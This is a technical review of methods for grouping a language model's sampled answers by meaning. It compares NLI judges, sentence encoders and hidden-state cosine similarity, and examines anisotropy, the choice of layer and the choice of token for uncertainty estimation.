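| Sentence encoder (GTR-T5-XXL) | No | 0.741 | 0.847 | 0.733 | 0.136 | 18.1 |
| | Yes | 0.650 | 0.935 | 0.715 | 0.329 | 18.1 |
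| Language model (Llama3.2-1B) | No | 0.723 | 0.825 | 0.710 | 0.050 | 4.6 |
| | Yes | 0.837 | 0.881 | 0.816 | 0.082 | 4.6 |
| Language model (Mistral-7B) | No | 0.681 | 0.877 | 0.700 | 4.436 | 20.0 |
| | Yes | 0.882 | 0.884 | 0.842 | 4.911 | 20.0 |
| Latent Semantic Clustering (Llama3-8B) | Yes | 0.883 | 0.937 | 0.879 | 0.007 | about 0 |

Without the problem in the input, the two separate language models do no better than the sentence encoders. With it, their F1 scores rise by 0.106 and 0.142, while the encoders' scores fall by 0.012 to 0.018. The language models have an advantage only when they process the problem as well, so they don't seem to be better at comparing short texts in general.

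Mistral-7B comes within 0.037 of Latent Semantic Clustering although it didn't generate the sub-questions. This is less surprising given that a transformer's hidden states depend only on its weights and the tokens it processes. A second copy of Llama3-8B would compute the same vectors from the same prompt and sub-question, apart from rounding, so the main advantage of using the generator itself is that it takes little computation. If the generator's activations aren't available, another model can process the text instead, but this takes extra time. The table probably overstates that time for Mistral-7B, which took 60 times as long as Llama3.2-1B with only about six times as many parameters.

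### Why the NLI model merges too much

When Lee and colleagues added the problem, the NLI model went from merging too little to merging almost everything. Its F1 score rose by 0.253, but it may not have judged meaning any better. A program that puts all the sub-questions in one group has a recall of 1, and its precision is the share of pairs that are equivalent. For the cookie problem, where three of the six pairs are equivalent, this gives an F1 of 0.67. If the share averaged 0.6 over all problems, merging everything could score as high as 0.75, which would beat the NLI model and all the sentence encoders. Lee and colleagues don't report this baseline.

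The likely cause is word overlap. The "in one day" sub-question shares six of its nine words with the 30-day one. The cookie problem has 56 words, so when it is placed before both sub-questions, the one-day input shares 62 of its 65 words with the 30-day input. Every word of the 30-day input also occurs in the one-day input, because the problem itself contains "will", "30" and "days".

NLI models often treat this kind of overlap as entailment. *Syntactic Data Augmentation Increases Robustness to Inference Heuristics* (2020) describes the lexical overlap heuristic, the assumption that a premise entails any sentence made entirely of its words. MNLI, a large training set for such models, contains many examples that fit the heuristic and very few that contradict it, so training on it does little to correct the heuristic. *Right for the Wrong Reasons* (2019) tested models on HANS, a set of sentence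 pairs for which the heuristic often fails. A simple model that ignores word order got at least 97 per cent of the entailing pairs right, but at most 3 per cent of the non-entailing pairs. *Unlearn Dataset Bias in Natural Language Inference by Fitting the Residual* (2019) also found that models with ordinary training almost always predict entailment on HANS, even for pairs like "The doctor visited the lawyer" and "The lawyer visited the doctor".

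DeBERTa is stronger than the models in those studies, and Lee and colleagues didn't check whether it relies on the heuristic. But the heuristic would produce this pattern of high recall and low precision. The task also suits an NLI model badly because entailment is a relation between statements that can be true or false, and the items here are questions.

With short questions, adding context can have the opposite effect. In *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing*, Pishehvar, Morandi and Viswanathan (2026) put each answer into a template with the labels "Question" and "Answer" before passing it to an NLI model. The model then gave lower entailment probabilities even to nearly identical answers, which inflated semantic entropy. They suspect the format was too unlike the model's training data, and they turned the template off by default. Hoche and colleagues also include the question,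 and their NLI model gave an average entailment probability of only 0.29 to pairs of the shortest and longest correct answers to the same question.

Researchers have tried to limit the problem by changing the judge's input or the judge itself. *SENECA* (2026) keeps the question but removes the instruction to answer in one brief sentence. *Fine-Tuning Large Language Models to Appropriately Abstain with Semantic Entropy* (2024) also tries Llama-3-70B-Instruct as the judge, giving it five worked examples of comparing two answers to a question. A general-purpose model can treat the question as a question rather than as more text to match, but it takes far more compute to run.

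Sentence encoders have the same trouble, but less severely. The three in the table average the vectors of all the tokens in a text, so when every text starts with the same long problem, most of each average is the same. Including the problem raises recall and lowers precision for all three. A short question should do less harm, and it may be necessary. Raveendran and colleagues add the question to each answer before encoding because "London" alone is ambiguous. Hoche and colleagues trained their encoder with the question in its input, and it does slightly worse without it.

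### How far to trust the scores

Lee and colleagues report no human check of the labels. Llama3-70B also belongs to the same family as the model whose hidden states it helps to assess, so the two may judge equivalence in similar ways, which would favour Latent Semantic Clustering. Mistral-7B, from a different developer, agrees with the labels better than Llama3.2-1B does, so model family can't fully explain the agreement, but Mistral-7B is also much larger. In the harder test by McCabe and colleagues, a language model agreed with a person on 84 per cent of pairs. If Llama3-70B's labels are about as reliable, a gap of 0.037 between two judges is hard to interpret.

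The labels also come from judging each pair separately, so they may not be transitive. If they aren't, no grouping can agree with all of them.

Each problem has so few sub-questions that the averages depend on how the evaluators treat empty cases. If a judge merges nothing, its precision is zero divided by zero, and the evaluators have to choose a value. The NLI model without context had a recall of 0.387, so it must have missed every equivalent pair in many problems, and its precision of 0.956 could depend heavily on the value they chose.

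The clustering algorithm also differs between the rows, and changing only the algorithm made a large difference to F1 on Llama3-8B's hidden states. Some of the gap between the NLI model and Latent Semantic Clustering could therefore come from the algorithm. The comparison with the encoders and the other language models is fairer, although Lee and colleagues describe tuning the threshold only for their own method.

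Llama3-8B has no reported result without the problem in the prompt, so its gain from context has to be inferred from the gains of Mistral-7B and Llama3.2-1B. Running it on the sub-questions alone would measure that gain directly. The test also covers only one dataset, one generator and the first step of each solution. The sub-questions are short and mostly differ by a few words, so the result is weak evidence about paragraph-length answers.

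### The argument from context

The case for using the generator's own states has three steps:

1. The model computes each final-token state from the prompt and the answer together.
2. The state can therefore carry the meaning that the answer has in that context.
3. The cosine similarity between two states shows how close those meanings are.

The first step is true of any transformer language model. In the test, both language models grouped the sub-questions much better after processing the problem, which supports the claim that hidden states can carry meaning in context.

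The claim about cosine similarity needs more support. Cosine similarity uses every entry of a hidden state. *KA2L* objects that if only some directions carry the answer's meaning, others that reflect its wording or length can outweigh them. The prompt is a particular worry because all the answers share it. It puts each answer in context, but it might also make all the states look alike. In the GSM8K test, the prompt contains instructions and a complete worked example as well as the problem, so the shared text is many times longer than the sub-question.

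### Hidden states that all point the same way

Hidden states tend to be similar to each other even when the texts have nothing in common, a property called anisotropy. A common measure of it is the average cosine similarity between randomly chosen tokens. In a space with thousands of dimensions, randomly directed vectors are almost at right angles, so their average would be close to 0. *Anisotropy Is Inherent to Self-Attention in Transformers* (2024) finds averages in real models that such random vectors would be very unlikely to produce. In *A Systematic Comparison of Multilingual Interpretability Methods Reveals Anisotropy-Driven Failures* (2026), the average for random inputs at the layers studied ranges from 0.86 to 0.99, depending on the model. *Ablating Archetypes* (2026) reports a much lower average, 0.36, between the centres of clusters of hidden states in Pythia-160m, a small language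 model.

A simple model shows what this does to cosine similarity. Suppose each hidden state is the sum of a shared vector *m* and a part *d* that is specific to the text. Suppose also that the specific parts all have the same length and are at right angles to *m*. If δ is the length of *d* divided by the length of *m*, and *c* is the cosine between the specific parts of two states, then

$$\cos(h_i,h_j)=\frac{1+\delta^2 c}{1+\delta^2}$$

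*Attention Mean Fields Predict Average Representation Dynamics and Reveal Context-Specific Computation* (2026) gives a rough idea of realistic values for δ. It computes an average vector for each item in a model's vocabulary and measures how far these vectors lie from their common centre. At the last layer of GPT-2, the typical distance is 0.3 times the length of the centre vector. With δ = 0.3, two states have a cosine of 0.92 if their specific parts are unrelated, and 0.99 if their specific parts have a cosine of 0.9. In the deeper layers of Gemma-2, the ratio is 0.6 to 0.7, so two states with unrelated specific parts would have a cosine of about 0.70.

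In this model, anisotropy compresses the scores but doesn't change their order, because the cosine still rises with *c*. A tuned threshold can then compensate if the shared part has about the same relative size for every question. That size may vary, however, because prompts differ in length and content.

Real hidden states are also less regular than the model. *All Bark and No Bite* (2021) found that a few "rogue" dimensions account for most of the cosine similarity between any two tokens. If those dimensions vary for reasons unrelated to meaning, they can change the ranking of the scores as well as their scale.

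Anisotropy also weakens one piece of evidence against hidden states. Hoche and colleagues found an average cosine of 0.87 between contradictory answers with the same ending, and concluded that the ending dominates the final-token state. They measured this on 491 pairs, according to their appendix, using the last layer of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, but they give no cosine for equivalent answers or unrelated texts at that layer. If unrelated texts also score around 0.87, the shared ending contributes little to the similarity. If equivalent answers score 0.95, a threshold could still separate them from contradictory ones.

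There is some evidence that differences in meaning remain detectable when answers share a prompt. In *Right Makes Might*, the hidden states at the token just before the final answer are clearly more similar for two correct solutions to the same maths problem than for pairs that include a wrong one. The best evidence is probably the GSM8K test, where all the sub-questions for a problem share one prompt and raw cosines still gave an F1 of 0.879 with a tuned threshold.

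### Subtracting the shared part

The usual remedy for anisotropy is mean-centring, or subtracting an average vector from every state before computing cosines. In *Ablating Archetypes*, this lowers the average cosine for Pythia-160m from 0.362 to 0.002. For sampled answers, the result depends on which average is subtracted.

The average of the answers to a single question is a bad choice of centre. *Neural Collapse Is Forbidden* (2026) proves that if *K* vectors have equal lengths after centring on their own mean, their average pairwise cosine is exactly −1/(*K* − 1). The centred vectors add up to zero, so the squared length of their sum is also zero. That squared length equals the *K* vectors' squared lengths plus the dot products of all *K*(*K* − 1) ordered pairs, so the dot products must average −1/(*K* − 1) times the squared length of each vector.

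For four answers, the average cosine after centring is always −1/3, whether the answers are paraphrases or contradictory claims. Centring therefore removes the information needed to recognise that all the answers agree. It also breaks the clustering, because each row of the similarity matrix now sums to 0 and every answer has a degree of 0. The normalized Laplacian requires dividing by the square root of the degree, so it can't be computed.

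Subtracting an average taken over many different prompts avoids this, but it removes only what all the prompts have in common and leaves what the current prompt adds. The gain can also be small. *From Associations to Activations* (2026) relates similarities between hidden states to models' behaviour in word-association tasks, and found that centring raised the share of variance explained at the best layer from 0.665 to 0.691.

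Another option is to subtract a vector for the prompt alone. *CASE* (Zhang, Zhou and Bollegala, 2025) has the closest test of this, though it used embedding models instead of a generator's raw states. The test used pairs of sentences that people had rated for similarity under a stated condition. For example, they rated two descriptions of women playing tennis in different colours 1 out of 5 for the colour of the dress and 5 for the name of the game. One of the embedding models, NV-Embed-v2, gave cosines of 0.48 and 0.62, which are in the right order but close together. Zhang and colleagues then subtracted the embedding of the condition. The table shows the rank correlation with human ratings before and after the subtraction.

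| Embedding model | Sentence encoded, condition as context | Condition encoded, sentence as context |
|---|---|---|
| NV-Embed-v2 | 0.221 to 0.170 | 0.339 to 0.376 |
| SFR-Embedding-Mistral | 0.119 to 0.195 | 0.183 to 0.204 |
| GTE-Qwen2-7B | 0.072 to 0.072 | 0.166 to 0.204 |
| Multilingual-E5-large | 0.038 to 0.111 | 0.061 to 0.154 |

Subtraction helps every model when the condition is the encoded text. But an answer to a question is more like a sentence with a condition as its context, and in that setup subtraction improves two models, leaves one unchanged and makes the best one worse. All the correlations are low, so these embeddings don't capture similarity under a condition very well with or without subtraction.

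*Readable, Faithful, Used* (2026) suggests why centring might fail for sampled answers. It compares the final-token states for 169 demographic groups with survey data. The states point in nearly the same direction, and subtracting that direction raised the correlation with the surveys from 0.185 to 0.301 when all the groups were pooled. Within sets of groups defined by the same attributes, such as age and political party, the correlation fell in all three sets tested, for instance from 0.455 to 0.375. Those sets also had the most similar states before the subtraction. Answers sampled for one question are more like groups within a set than like the whole pool, so centring could make them harder to tell apart even if it improves comparisons across questions.

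## Which layer to read

Lee and colleagues ran Latent Semantic Clustering on layer 16 of Llama3-8B-Instruct's 32 layers. An answer's vector differs from layer to layer, so two answers can be similar at one layer but not at another.

### What changes with depth

Before the first layer, a token's vector depends only on the token. The answers "It is Canberra." and "It is Sydney." both end in a full stop, so their final-token states start identical, with a cosine of 1. The early layers mix in little information from the preceding tokens, so their vectors still mostly reflect individual words.

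The last layer's vector is used only to predict the next token. After a complete answer, that token is usually a line break or an end marker, whatever the answer was, so the vector can predict it while keeping little of the answer's meaning. The middle layers might avoid both problems.

Acevedo, Laio and Baroni (2026), in *Differential syntactic and semantic encoding in LLMs*, tested each layer of DeepSeek-V3, which has 671 billion parameters. They paired about 2,000 sentences, such as "We must carefully observe the rules", with paraphrases, such as "The rules must be followed with care". At each layer, they checked whether two sentences whose hidden states are close neighbours also have paraphrases whose hidden states are close neighbours. The score is 0 for unrelated sets of sentences and 1 for a perfect match. It was low in the early layers, high in the central ones, and dropped clearly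 only at the last layer. Qwen2-7b and Gemma3-12b behaved similarly.

Acevedo and colleagues also paired the sentences with others that had the same grammar but an unrelated meaning, like "We can barely see the stars". Using the vectors of the last six tokens, they found scores above 0.7 for these pairs at every layer. The central layers therefore gain information about meaning but keep information about form, so form can still affect cosine similarity.

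### The case for the middle

The broadest evidence comes from *Layer by Layer* (Skean, Arefin and colleagues, 2025), which used each layer's output as a text embedding in 32 classification, clustering and reranking tasks. The models included Pythia and Llama3, which predict the next token, and BERT, which reads text in both directions. In nearly every task some intermediate layer beat the last one, with an average gain of 2 to 16 per cent. The best layer was often near the middle.

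To explain this, they computed seven measures at every layer. Three describe how widely the vectors spread, one describes how sharply the path from token to token turns, and three describe how stable a text's vector is under small edits such as swapped characters. One of the measures of spread, prompt entropy, uses the eigenvalues λ<sub>*i*</sub> of the matrix of dot products between a prompt's token vectors:

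$$S=-\sum_i p_i\log p_i,\qquad p_i=\frac{\lambda_i}{\sum_j\lambda_j}$$

The entropy of a prompt's token vectors is 0 if they all point the same way, and log *N* if there are *N* vectors of equal length at right angles to each other. It falls sharply in the middle layers of Pythia but stays fairly level across the layers of BERT. Skean and colleagues think that the middle layers of next-token predictors discard superficial detail and keep what matters for downstream tasks.

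All seven measures were strongly related to task scores across the layers of Pythia-410M. This supports the explanation only modestly, because the result comes from one small model, and any two quantities that change smoothly with depth tend to be related. The tasks also compare separate texts, whereas sampled answers share a long prompt and may differ by one word.

### Newer tests favour somewhat later layers

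*On the Persistent Effects of Lexicality in Large Language Models* (Rizwan, Haider and colleagues, 2026) reports a test much closer to the problem of grouping answers. Each item has three texts: an original, a paraphrase, and a distractor that shares most of the original's words but means something else. A layer succeeds on an item if the original and the paraphrase are closer to each other than either is to the distractor. The paper's distances rank pairs exactly as cosine similarity does.

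In Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3, final-token states got little or no better at separating paraphrases from distractors through the middle of the network. They improved only in later layers, and shared wording still caused errors at every depth. On several types of embedding task, performance dipped at 40 to 60 per cent of the model's depth and then recovered. Rizwan and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to recover each token's identity from its hidden state, and these did worst in roughly the same middle layers. So the middle layers had lost some information about wording without a matching gain in information about meaning.

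Layer 16 of 32 is in the middle of that weak range, which undermines the assumption that the halfway layer is a safe default. The range comes from a different model, though, so layer 16 may not be a bad choice for Llama3-8B-Instruct.

Other recent tests also point to later layers. *ReverseEOL* (2026) compared layers of LLaMA-2-7B, Mistral-7B and Qwen2-7B on sentence-similarity tasks and found that the last layer was never the best, while the one before it was usually the best or close to it. One of its two prompting methods has the model sum up a sentence in one word. The next token then depends on the sentence's meaning, so the late layers are more likely to represent that meaning than they are after a finished answer. *LLM-based Embeddings* (2026) selected layers 20 to 27 for LLaMA-2-7B and five layers between 26 and 31 for Qwen-3-8B. It used attention values, which are intermediate vectors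 inside each layer, so its choices may not carry over to hidden states.

The type of model also matters. Jiang, Yang and Tam (2026), in *Layer-wise Representation Dynamics*, ran the same texts through 31 models and measured where the main directions of variation among the texts rotate most between adjacent layers. On average, this happened 56 per cent of the way through encoders like BERT and 78 per cent of the way through ordinary language models. In the language models, each text's nearest neighbours also changed less from layer to layer towards the end. The choice among late layers, excluding the last, may therefore affect the groups less than the choice among early ones.

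### Lee and colleagues' own layer tests

Lee and colleagues plotted clustering quality by layer for the maths sub-questions from GSM8K. Middle and later layers had higher F1 scores and accuracy than early ones. This is a reason to avoid early layers, but not to prefer middle layers to later ones.

They also don't say whether they retuned the eigenvalue threshold τ for each layer. The typical cosine between hidden states changes with depth, so a threshold tuned at layer 16 could split or merge answers too much at layer 28, even if the vectors there separated the meanings better. Comparing layers fairly requires retuning τ at each one.

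In a second test, on BioASQ's biomedical questions, they concatenated the final-token states of two layers and clustered the resulting vectors. The scores are for discrete semantic entropy.

| Layers | AUROC | AUARC |
|---|---|---|
| 16 | 0.8654 | 0.7152 |
| 16 and 8 | 0.8680 | 0.7157 |
| 16 and 24 | 0.8649 | 0.7139 |
| 16 and 32 | 0.8639 | 0.7136 |

Lee and colleagues describe the second row as a slight improvement, but they give no error bars. If the test had 400 questions, half of them answered correctly, each AUROC would have a standard error of about 0.018. Even if the errors in two rows had a correlation of 0.99, the difference between their AUROCs would have a standard error of 0.0026, which equals the gain from adding layer 8. The test would have 40,000 pairs of one right and one wrong answer, so this gain would mean that 104 more pairs were in the correct order. A change in the score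 of one wrong answer could produce the whole gain if it moved that answer past 104 right ones. The ranking of the four rows is therefore not evidence that any combination is better.

The table also says little about the layers individually, since layers 8, 24 and 32 never appear alone. Joining two vectors doesn't give them equal weight, either. If the state at the second layer is ρ times as long as the state at layer 16, for both answers, the cosine of the joined vectors is

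$$\frac{c_{16}+\rho^2 c_{\text{other}}}{1+\rho^2}$$

where *c*<sub>16</sub> and *c*<sub>other</sub> are the cosines at the two layers. Hidden states usually grow longer with depth, because each layer adds its output to the vector it receives. If the state at layer 8 is half as long as the one at layer 16, it contributes only 20 per cent of the joint cosine. If the state at layer 32 is three times as long, it contributes 90 per cent. Lee and colleagues don't mention rescaling the states first. Without rescaling, the bottom row could be largely a test of the last layer, and it is only 0.0015 below the top one. On this task the last layer may not be much worse than the middle.

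### A clearer preference for the middle in INSIDE

Chen, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *INSIDE*, found that depth had a larger effect. Their EigenScore measures how widely the hidden states of sampled answers spread, without grouping the answers. When they compared its AUROC layer by layer with LLaMA-7B on CoQA, layers near the middle did much better than shallow or final layers. Throughout the paper, they use the final token's hidden state at half the model's depth.

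This result supports reading the middle layers for EigenScore, but it may not apply to clustering by cosine similarity. Unlike cosine similarity, EigenScore depends on the lengths of the vectors as well as their directions, so a few very large entries can dominate it. Chen and colleagues observed many extreme values in LLaMA-7B's second-to-last layer and clip the top and bottom 0.2 per cent. The test also covers only one older model and one dataset.

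The layer's number is also ambiguous. LLaMA-7B has 32 layers, so the middle one should be 16, but it is listed as 17 in the caption to the layer test, probably because the two counts start at different points. Anyone who copies a layer number from a paper has to check whether the software counts the input vectors as a layer.

### How defaults distort comparisons

*OpenHalDet* (Li, Fang and colleagues, 2026), a later benchmark, compares 16 methods for detecting wrong answers on the same model outputs. It changes EigenScore's default setting to read the "last available layer" and average over an answer's tokens. This may not be the model's last layer, because the default pipeline saves only a window of middle layers. Two people running the same code could therefore read different depths if they saved different layers.

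The next table compares EigenScore with lexical similarity, a measure of how many words the sampled answers share. The figures from Li and colleagues are averages over question-answering datasets.

| Study | Model | EigenScore (AUROC) | Lexical similarity (AUROC) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chen and colleagues, CoQA | LLaMA-7B | 0.804 | 0.748 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.1-8B | 0.620 | 0.657 |
| Li and colleagues | Llama-3.2-3B | 0.645 | 0.710 |
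| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-8B | 0.594 | 0.595 |
| Li and colleagues | Qwen3-14B | 0.598 | 0.609 |

Several differences besides the layer could help explain EigenScore's fall. Li and colleagues drew five answers at a temperature of 1.0, whereas Chen and colleagues drew ten at 0.5, and the models, datasets and correctness labels also differ. Semantic entropy, which uses no hidden states, scored only 0.59 to 0.66 on the same question-answering data, so part of the fall must have a cause other than the layer. The reversed ranking, with lexical similarity beating EigenScore on all four newer models, is more suspicious, and the choice of layer and token is one plausible reason for it. Rerunning EigenScore on the same sampled answers with the original middle layer and final token would show how much those choices matter.

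A layer can contain the information even if one method scores poorly on it. In the same benchmark, a trained classifier called SAPLMA, which also reads the last available layer by default, scores 0.81 on Llama-3.1-8B. It learns from labelled examples which directions distinguish right answers from wrong ones. EigenScore doesn't learn from labels, so irrelevant variation can hide the useful part. The best layer for a trained method may therefore be a poor one for raw similarity.

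Pooling all the layers avoids having to choose one. Dong, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this in *Beyond Tokens* for speculative decoding, where a small model drafts text and a larger one checks it. They train a small network to estimate, from hidden states, how likely each model is to express the meaning of a drafted reasoning step. With DeepSeek-R1-32B as the larger model, switching from the last layer to all layers raised accuracy on the AIME24 maths problems from 0.400 to 0.553. AIME24 has only 30 problems, so the gain is four or five problems, but accuracy also rose on the other three benchmarks and with a second large model. Pooling usually slowed generation, and on AIME24 output fell from 130 to 116 tokens per second. Dong and colleagues didn't test a single middle layer, so their result shows that the last layer alone is weaker than all layers together, but not that pooling is necessary.

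Default layers matter most when researchers tune the layer for their own method but run competing methods with their published settings. A competing method can then score worse because its default layer suits an older model, and the result will look like a weakness in the method itself. It would be fairer to choose every method's layer by the same procedure, using questions that are not in the final evaluation.

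### Choosing a layer in practice

The labels needed to choose a layer depend on the purpose. If the goal is to group answers accurately, somebody has to sort the sampled answers to each question by meaning. Sorting ten answers to each of 100 questions, or 1,000 answers in total, yields 4,500 labelled pairs. If the goal is to flag wrong answers, questions with known answers are enough.

1. Save the final-token states at every second or fourth layer while the model writes its answers. Even all 32 layers of an 8-billion-parameter model take only about 5 megabytes for ten answers.
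2. Tune τ separately at each layer, and compute F1 for grouping or AUROC for flagging errors.
3. Resample the questions many times and recompute the differences between layers, to see which differences persist.
4. Choose a layer from the middle of a broad range of good ones, and test it once on new questions.

Trying 32 layers with ten thresholds each gives 320 combinations, and the one that scores best on 100 questions will do so partly by luck. *LLM-based Embeddings* therefore kept its selection data separate from its test data. It also found that combining a few strong layers made the result less sensitive to any one of them. Some models need more care than others. In *Generative vs. Encoder Large Language Models for ASR Evaluation* (2026), which compares similarity scores with human judgments, the choice among the last ten layers mattered more for Sentence-CamemBERT-large than for Qwen3-Embedding-8B.

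If labels are scarce, triplets like those of Rizwan and colleagues are an easy substitute. Each triplet contains a real answer, a paraphrase of it, and a copy with a changed date, name or negation. All three should come after the original prompt, so that the test includes the shared context. The measures of Skean and colleagues need no labels, but stability under swapped characters is a poor proxy for recognising a paraphrase.

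When there is no data to tune on, a layer between 16 and 27 is a reasonable starting point for a 32-layer model. The upper layers in that range avoid the mid-depth dip that Rizwan and colleagues found, but for EigenScore the evidence still favours the model's middle layers.

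## Which token stands for the answer

An answer of ten tokens has ten hidden states at each layer, and a method that compares answers has to reduce them to one vector. Latent Semantic Clustering keeps only the state at the last token. Other methods average the states or use the state at a special token that comes after the answer.

### Why the last token

Language models use causal attention, so a token's hidden state doesn't depend on later tokens. Suppose one sampled answer is "The capital is Canberra." and another is "The capital is Sydney." The states for "The", "capital" and "is" are identical in both, because the model computed them from the same prompt and words. The states first differ at the city's name.

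In a causal language model, each token's state can draw only on the text up to that token, so only the last token's state can reflect the whole answer. An average over all the tokens includes states computed before the model had generated enough text to determine its answer. Averaging is a natural choice in encoders such as BERT, where every token's vector can draw on the full text.

Causal attention allows the last state to carry the whole answer's meaning, but training rewards the last layer's state only for predicting the next token. If *h* is that state, *v<sub>y</sub>* is the output vector of the token that actually came next, and the sum covers the whole vocabulary, the training loss is

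$$-\log\frac{\exp(h\cdot v_y)}{\sum_{x}\exp(h\cdot v_x)}$$

*LLM-based Embeddings* points out that this has the form of a contrastive loss, which pulls *h* towards one vector and pushes it away from the rest. Two texts with the same likely next token can therefore end in similar states even if their subjects differ. In the paper's example, a chief executive says that a merger deal was "done" and a surgeon says the same of a patient's procedure. The two states just before "done" may be close together.

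There is good evidence that the last state mostly helps predict the next token. In *Pool Me Wisely* (2025), predictions from Llama3-8B's last state had the correct next token in the top ten 90.6 per cent of the time on a set of short stories, compared with 56.0 per cent for an average over tokens. In *LLM-based Embeddings*, which also tested predictions of tokens further ahead, the last state was best for the next token, but its score dropped sharply for the one after that. An average of attention values, another kind of internal vector, then did better by 10 to 15 points.

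### The last word, the full stop and the end marker

Several tokens could count as the last one. In "It is Canberra.", the last word is "Canberra", and its state depends directly on the name. The model uses the full stop's state to predict the end-of-sequence token, which marks the end of the answer. To get the end-of-sequence token's own state, the software has to run the model for one more step, because generation normally stops as soon as the model draws that token.

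The choice of token matters most when sampled answers end differently. If one answer is "Canberra" and another is "Canberra.", a program that reads the last visible token compares the hidden state of a name with that of a period. A length limit can also cut an answer off mid-sentence. Reading the end-of-sequence token gives every complete answer the same final token, so any difference between the states comes from the preceding text.

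Lee and colleagues probably avoided most of this problem in their test on maths sub-questions, since questions nearly always end in a question mark. In the example about Shannon's cookies, the words that change the meaning ("in one day" or "in 30 days") also come right before the question mark, which suits a final-token state well. An answer that opens with the key fact and then adds several words of explanation is harder to judge from its final-token state.

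### The shared-ending test

Hoche and colleagues designed their shared-ending test for that harder case. They sampled ten answers to each question from Natural Questions and looked for a correct and an incorrect answer with the same last four words. One such pair is "Heath Ledger played the role in the film." and "Jack Nicholson played the role in the film." With the question in context, the final-token states of the two answers in a pair had an average cosine similarity of 0.87.

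A threshold could still work if equivalent pairs score higher, but how well also depends on the spread of the scores, which Hoche and colleagues don't report. Suppose equivalent pairs average 0.95 and the scores for both kinds of pair are normally distributed. A random equivalent pair then scores higher than a random contradictory pair 99.8 per cent of the time if the standard deviation is 0.02, but 76 per cent of the time if it is 0.08.

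The more serious risk is that contradictory answers with the same ending score higher than equivalent answers with different endings. "It was Heath Ledger." should match the first answer about the film, but the two end in different words. A full test would measure both equivalent and contradictory pairs, each with shared and with different endings. Hoche and colleagues measured one of these four kinds of pair. Rizwan and colleagues came closer with triplets that set a paraphrase against a distractor with similar wording, and shared wording caused errors at every depth. The risk is therefore real, but its size for sampled answers is unknown.

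The test also used the last layer, where the link to the next token is most direct. States from this layer are still of some use. Hoche and colleagues used the spread of these states to flag wrong answers and got an average AUROC of about 0.64, compared with 0.68 for a sentence encoder.

### Averaging over the answer

In INSIDE, Chen and colleagues report that EigenScore works better with the last token's state than with an average over tokens. But in their test, which used LLaMA-7B on CoQA, the last-token state came from a middle layer and the average came from the final layer. Last-token states also do much worse in the final layer, so the choice of layer could explain the whole difference.

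Tests on other tasks mostly favour averaging. Acevedo and colleagues informally tried last-token states and found the same patterns as with several tokens, but a weaker signal. *Can Failed Trajectories Reveal Where Agents Go Wrong?* (2026) uses hidden states to find the step at which an AI agent made its decisive mistake. Averaging over a step's tokens was more accurate than using the last token in seven of eight combinations of model and dataset, and tied in the other. At the largest gap, averaging was 40.3 per cent accurate and the last token 24.8 per cent.

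In *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026) asked Qwen3-14B to imagine the scenes in 1,024 image captions. They checked whether captions with similar hidden states belonged to images that are also similar according to a vision model. An average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410 on this test, higher than any single token. An average over the prompt's tokens scored 0.184. Averaging didn't help for the prompt, which fits the idea that early prompt tokens lack information about later ones.

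This result may not carry over to grouping answers. The text stopped after 128 tokens, so the "last" token probably fell in the middle of a passage more often than at the end of an answer. More importantly, Wang and colleagues wanted vectors that represent the caption, and combining several random runs on the same caption raised the score further. But semantic clustering has to tell apart several runs on the same prompt, and a vector that captures their shared subject very well could make the answers harder to distinguish.

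Shared openings make this worse. "The capital of Australia is Canberra." has about seven tokens, counting the full stop, and the version with Sydney has the same first five states. To simplify, suppose those five states are one vector *p*, and the last two are *q* in one answer and *r* in the other. All three vectors have length 1. If *q* and *r* have a cosine of 0.6 with each other and 0.5 with *p*, the cosine between the two averages is

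$$\frac{25+20(0.5)+4(0.6)}{25+20(0.5)+4}=0.96$$

The final-token states have a cosine similarity of only 0.6, so averaging the states across tokens hides most of the difference. Averaging doesn't raise the similarity of a paraphrase such as "Canberra is the capital of Australia." in the same way, because that answer opens differently. Two contradictory answers with the same sentence structure could then look more alike than two paraphrases.

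Whether the final-token state or the average over all tokens works better probably depends on where the key fact, such as a name, appears in the answer. If the name comes last, the final-token state is close to it, while the average includes many earlier states that are identical across answers with the same opening words. If the name comes first, every state in the answer can reflect it. The average includes the name's own state, but the final-token state depends on attention to carry the name through the rest of the sentence. Real samples mix both word orders, so the two options should be tested on the same answers.

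Switching between them also requires retuning the similarity threshold. *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions* (2026) reports a related problem with probes, which score a text by how far its hidden state points in a chosen direction. Directions fitted to last-token states always did worse when applied to every token, with the highest score kept. The paper didn't fit new directions to all the tokens, so the result shows only that directions fitted to the last token don't transfer well.

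### End-of-sequence states and longer answers

Oh and Lee (2025), in *Latent Self-Consistency for Reliable Majority-Set Selection in Short- and Long-Answer Reasoning*, tested end-of-sequence states by sampling ten answers to each question and choosing the one most similar to the others. Their own method, Latent Self-Consistency, uses trained summary tokens instead. Consistency is the percentage of questions for which the chosen answer has the most common meaning, with GPT-4.1 judging free-form answers. The table shows consistency on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions.

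| How the answer is chosen | Llama3.1-8B | Qwen3-8B | Llama3.3-70B |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 73.7 | 73.7 | 77.4 |
| Average of six end-of-sequence tokens | 75.5 | 75.4 | 77.6 |
| End-of-sequence token | 83.8 | 87.8 | 89.7 |
| State that predicts the end-of-sequence token | 84.8 | 89.2 | 89.7 |
| Trained summary tokens | 93.0 | 94.0 | 94.1 |

In Oh and Lee's results, the trained tokens beat the best single end-of-sequence state by 4.4 to 8.2 points, a smaller gap than the 5 to 17 points they describe over the best end-of-sequence variant. Only the six-token version trails by about 17 points or more. It is hardly better than choosing at random, so the repeated markers seem to destroy most of the useful signal.

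A single untrained state achieves 58 to 76 per cent of the trained tokens' improvement over random choice. It also scores 3 to 13 points higher than having the language model read all ten answers and pick the most consistent one. But picking one central answer is easier than sorting all ten into groups, so these scores don't show how accurate the groups would be.

The choice between the final visible token and the end marker made little difference. The two variants have identical accuracies, to one decimal place, on four short-answer tasks with all three models, which is surprising because they use different vectors. If they also led to the same choices on TruthfulQA, the small differences in consistency there could be noise from the judge.

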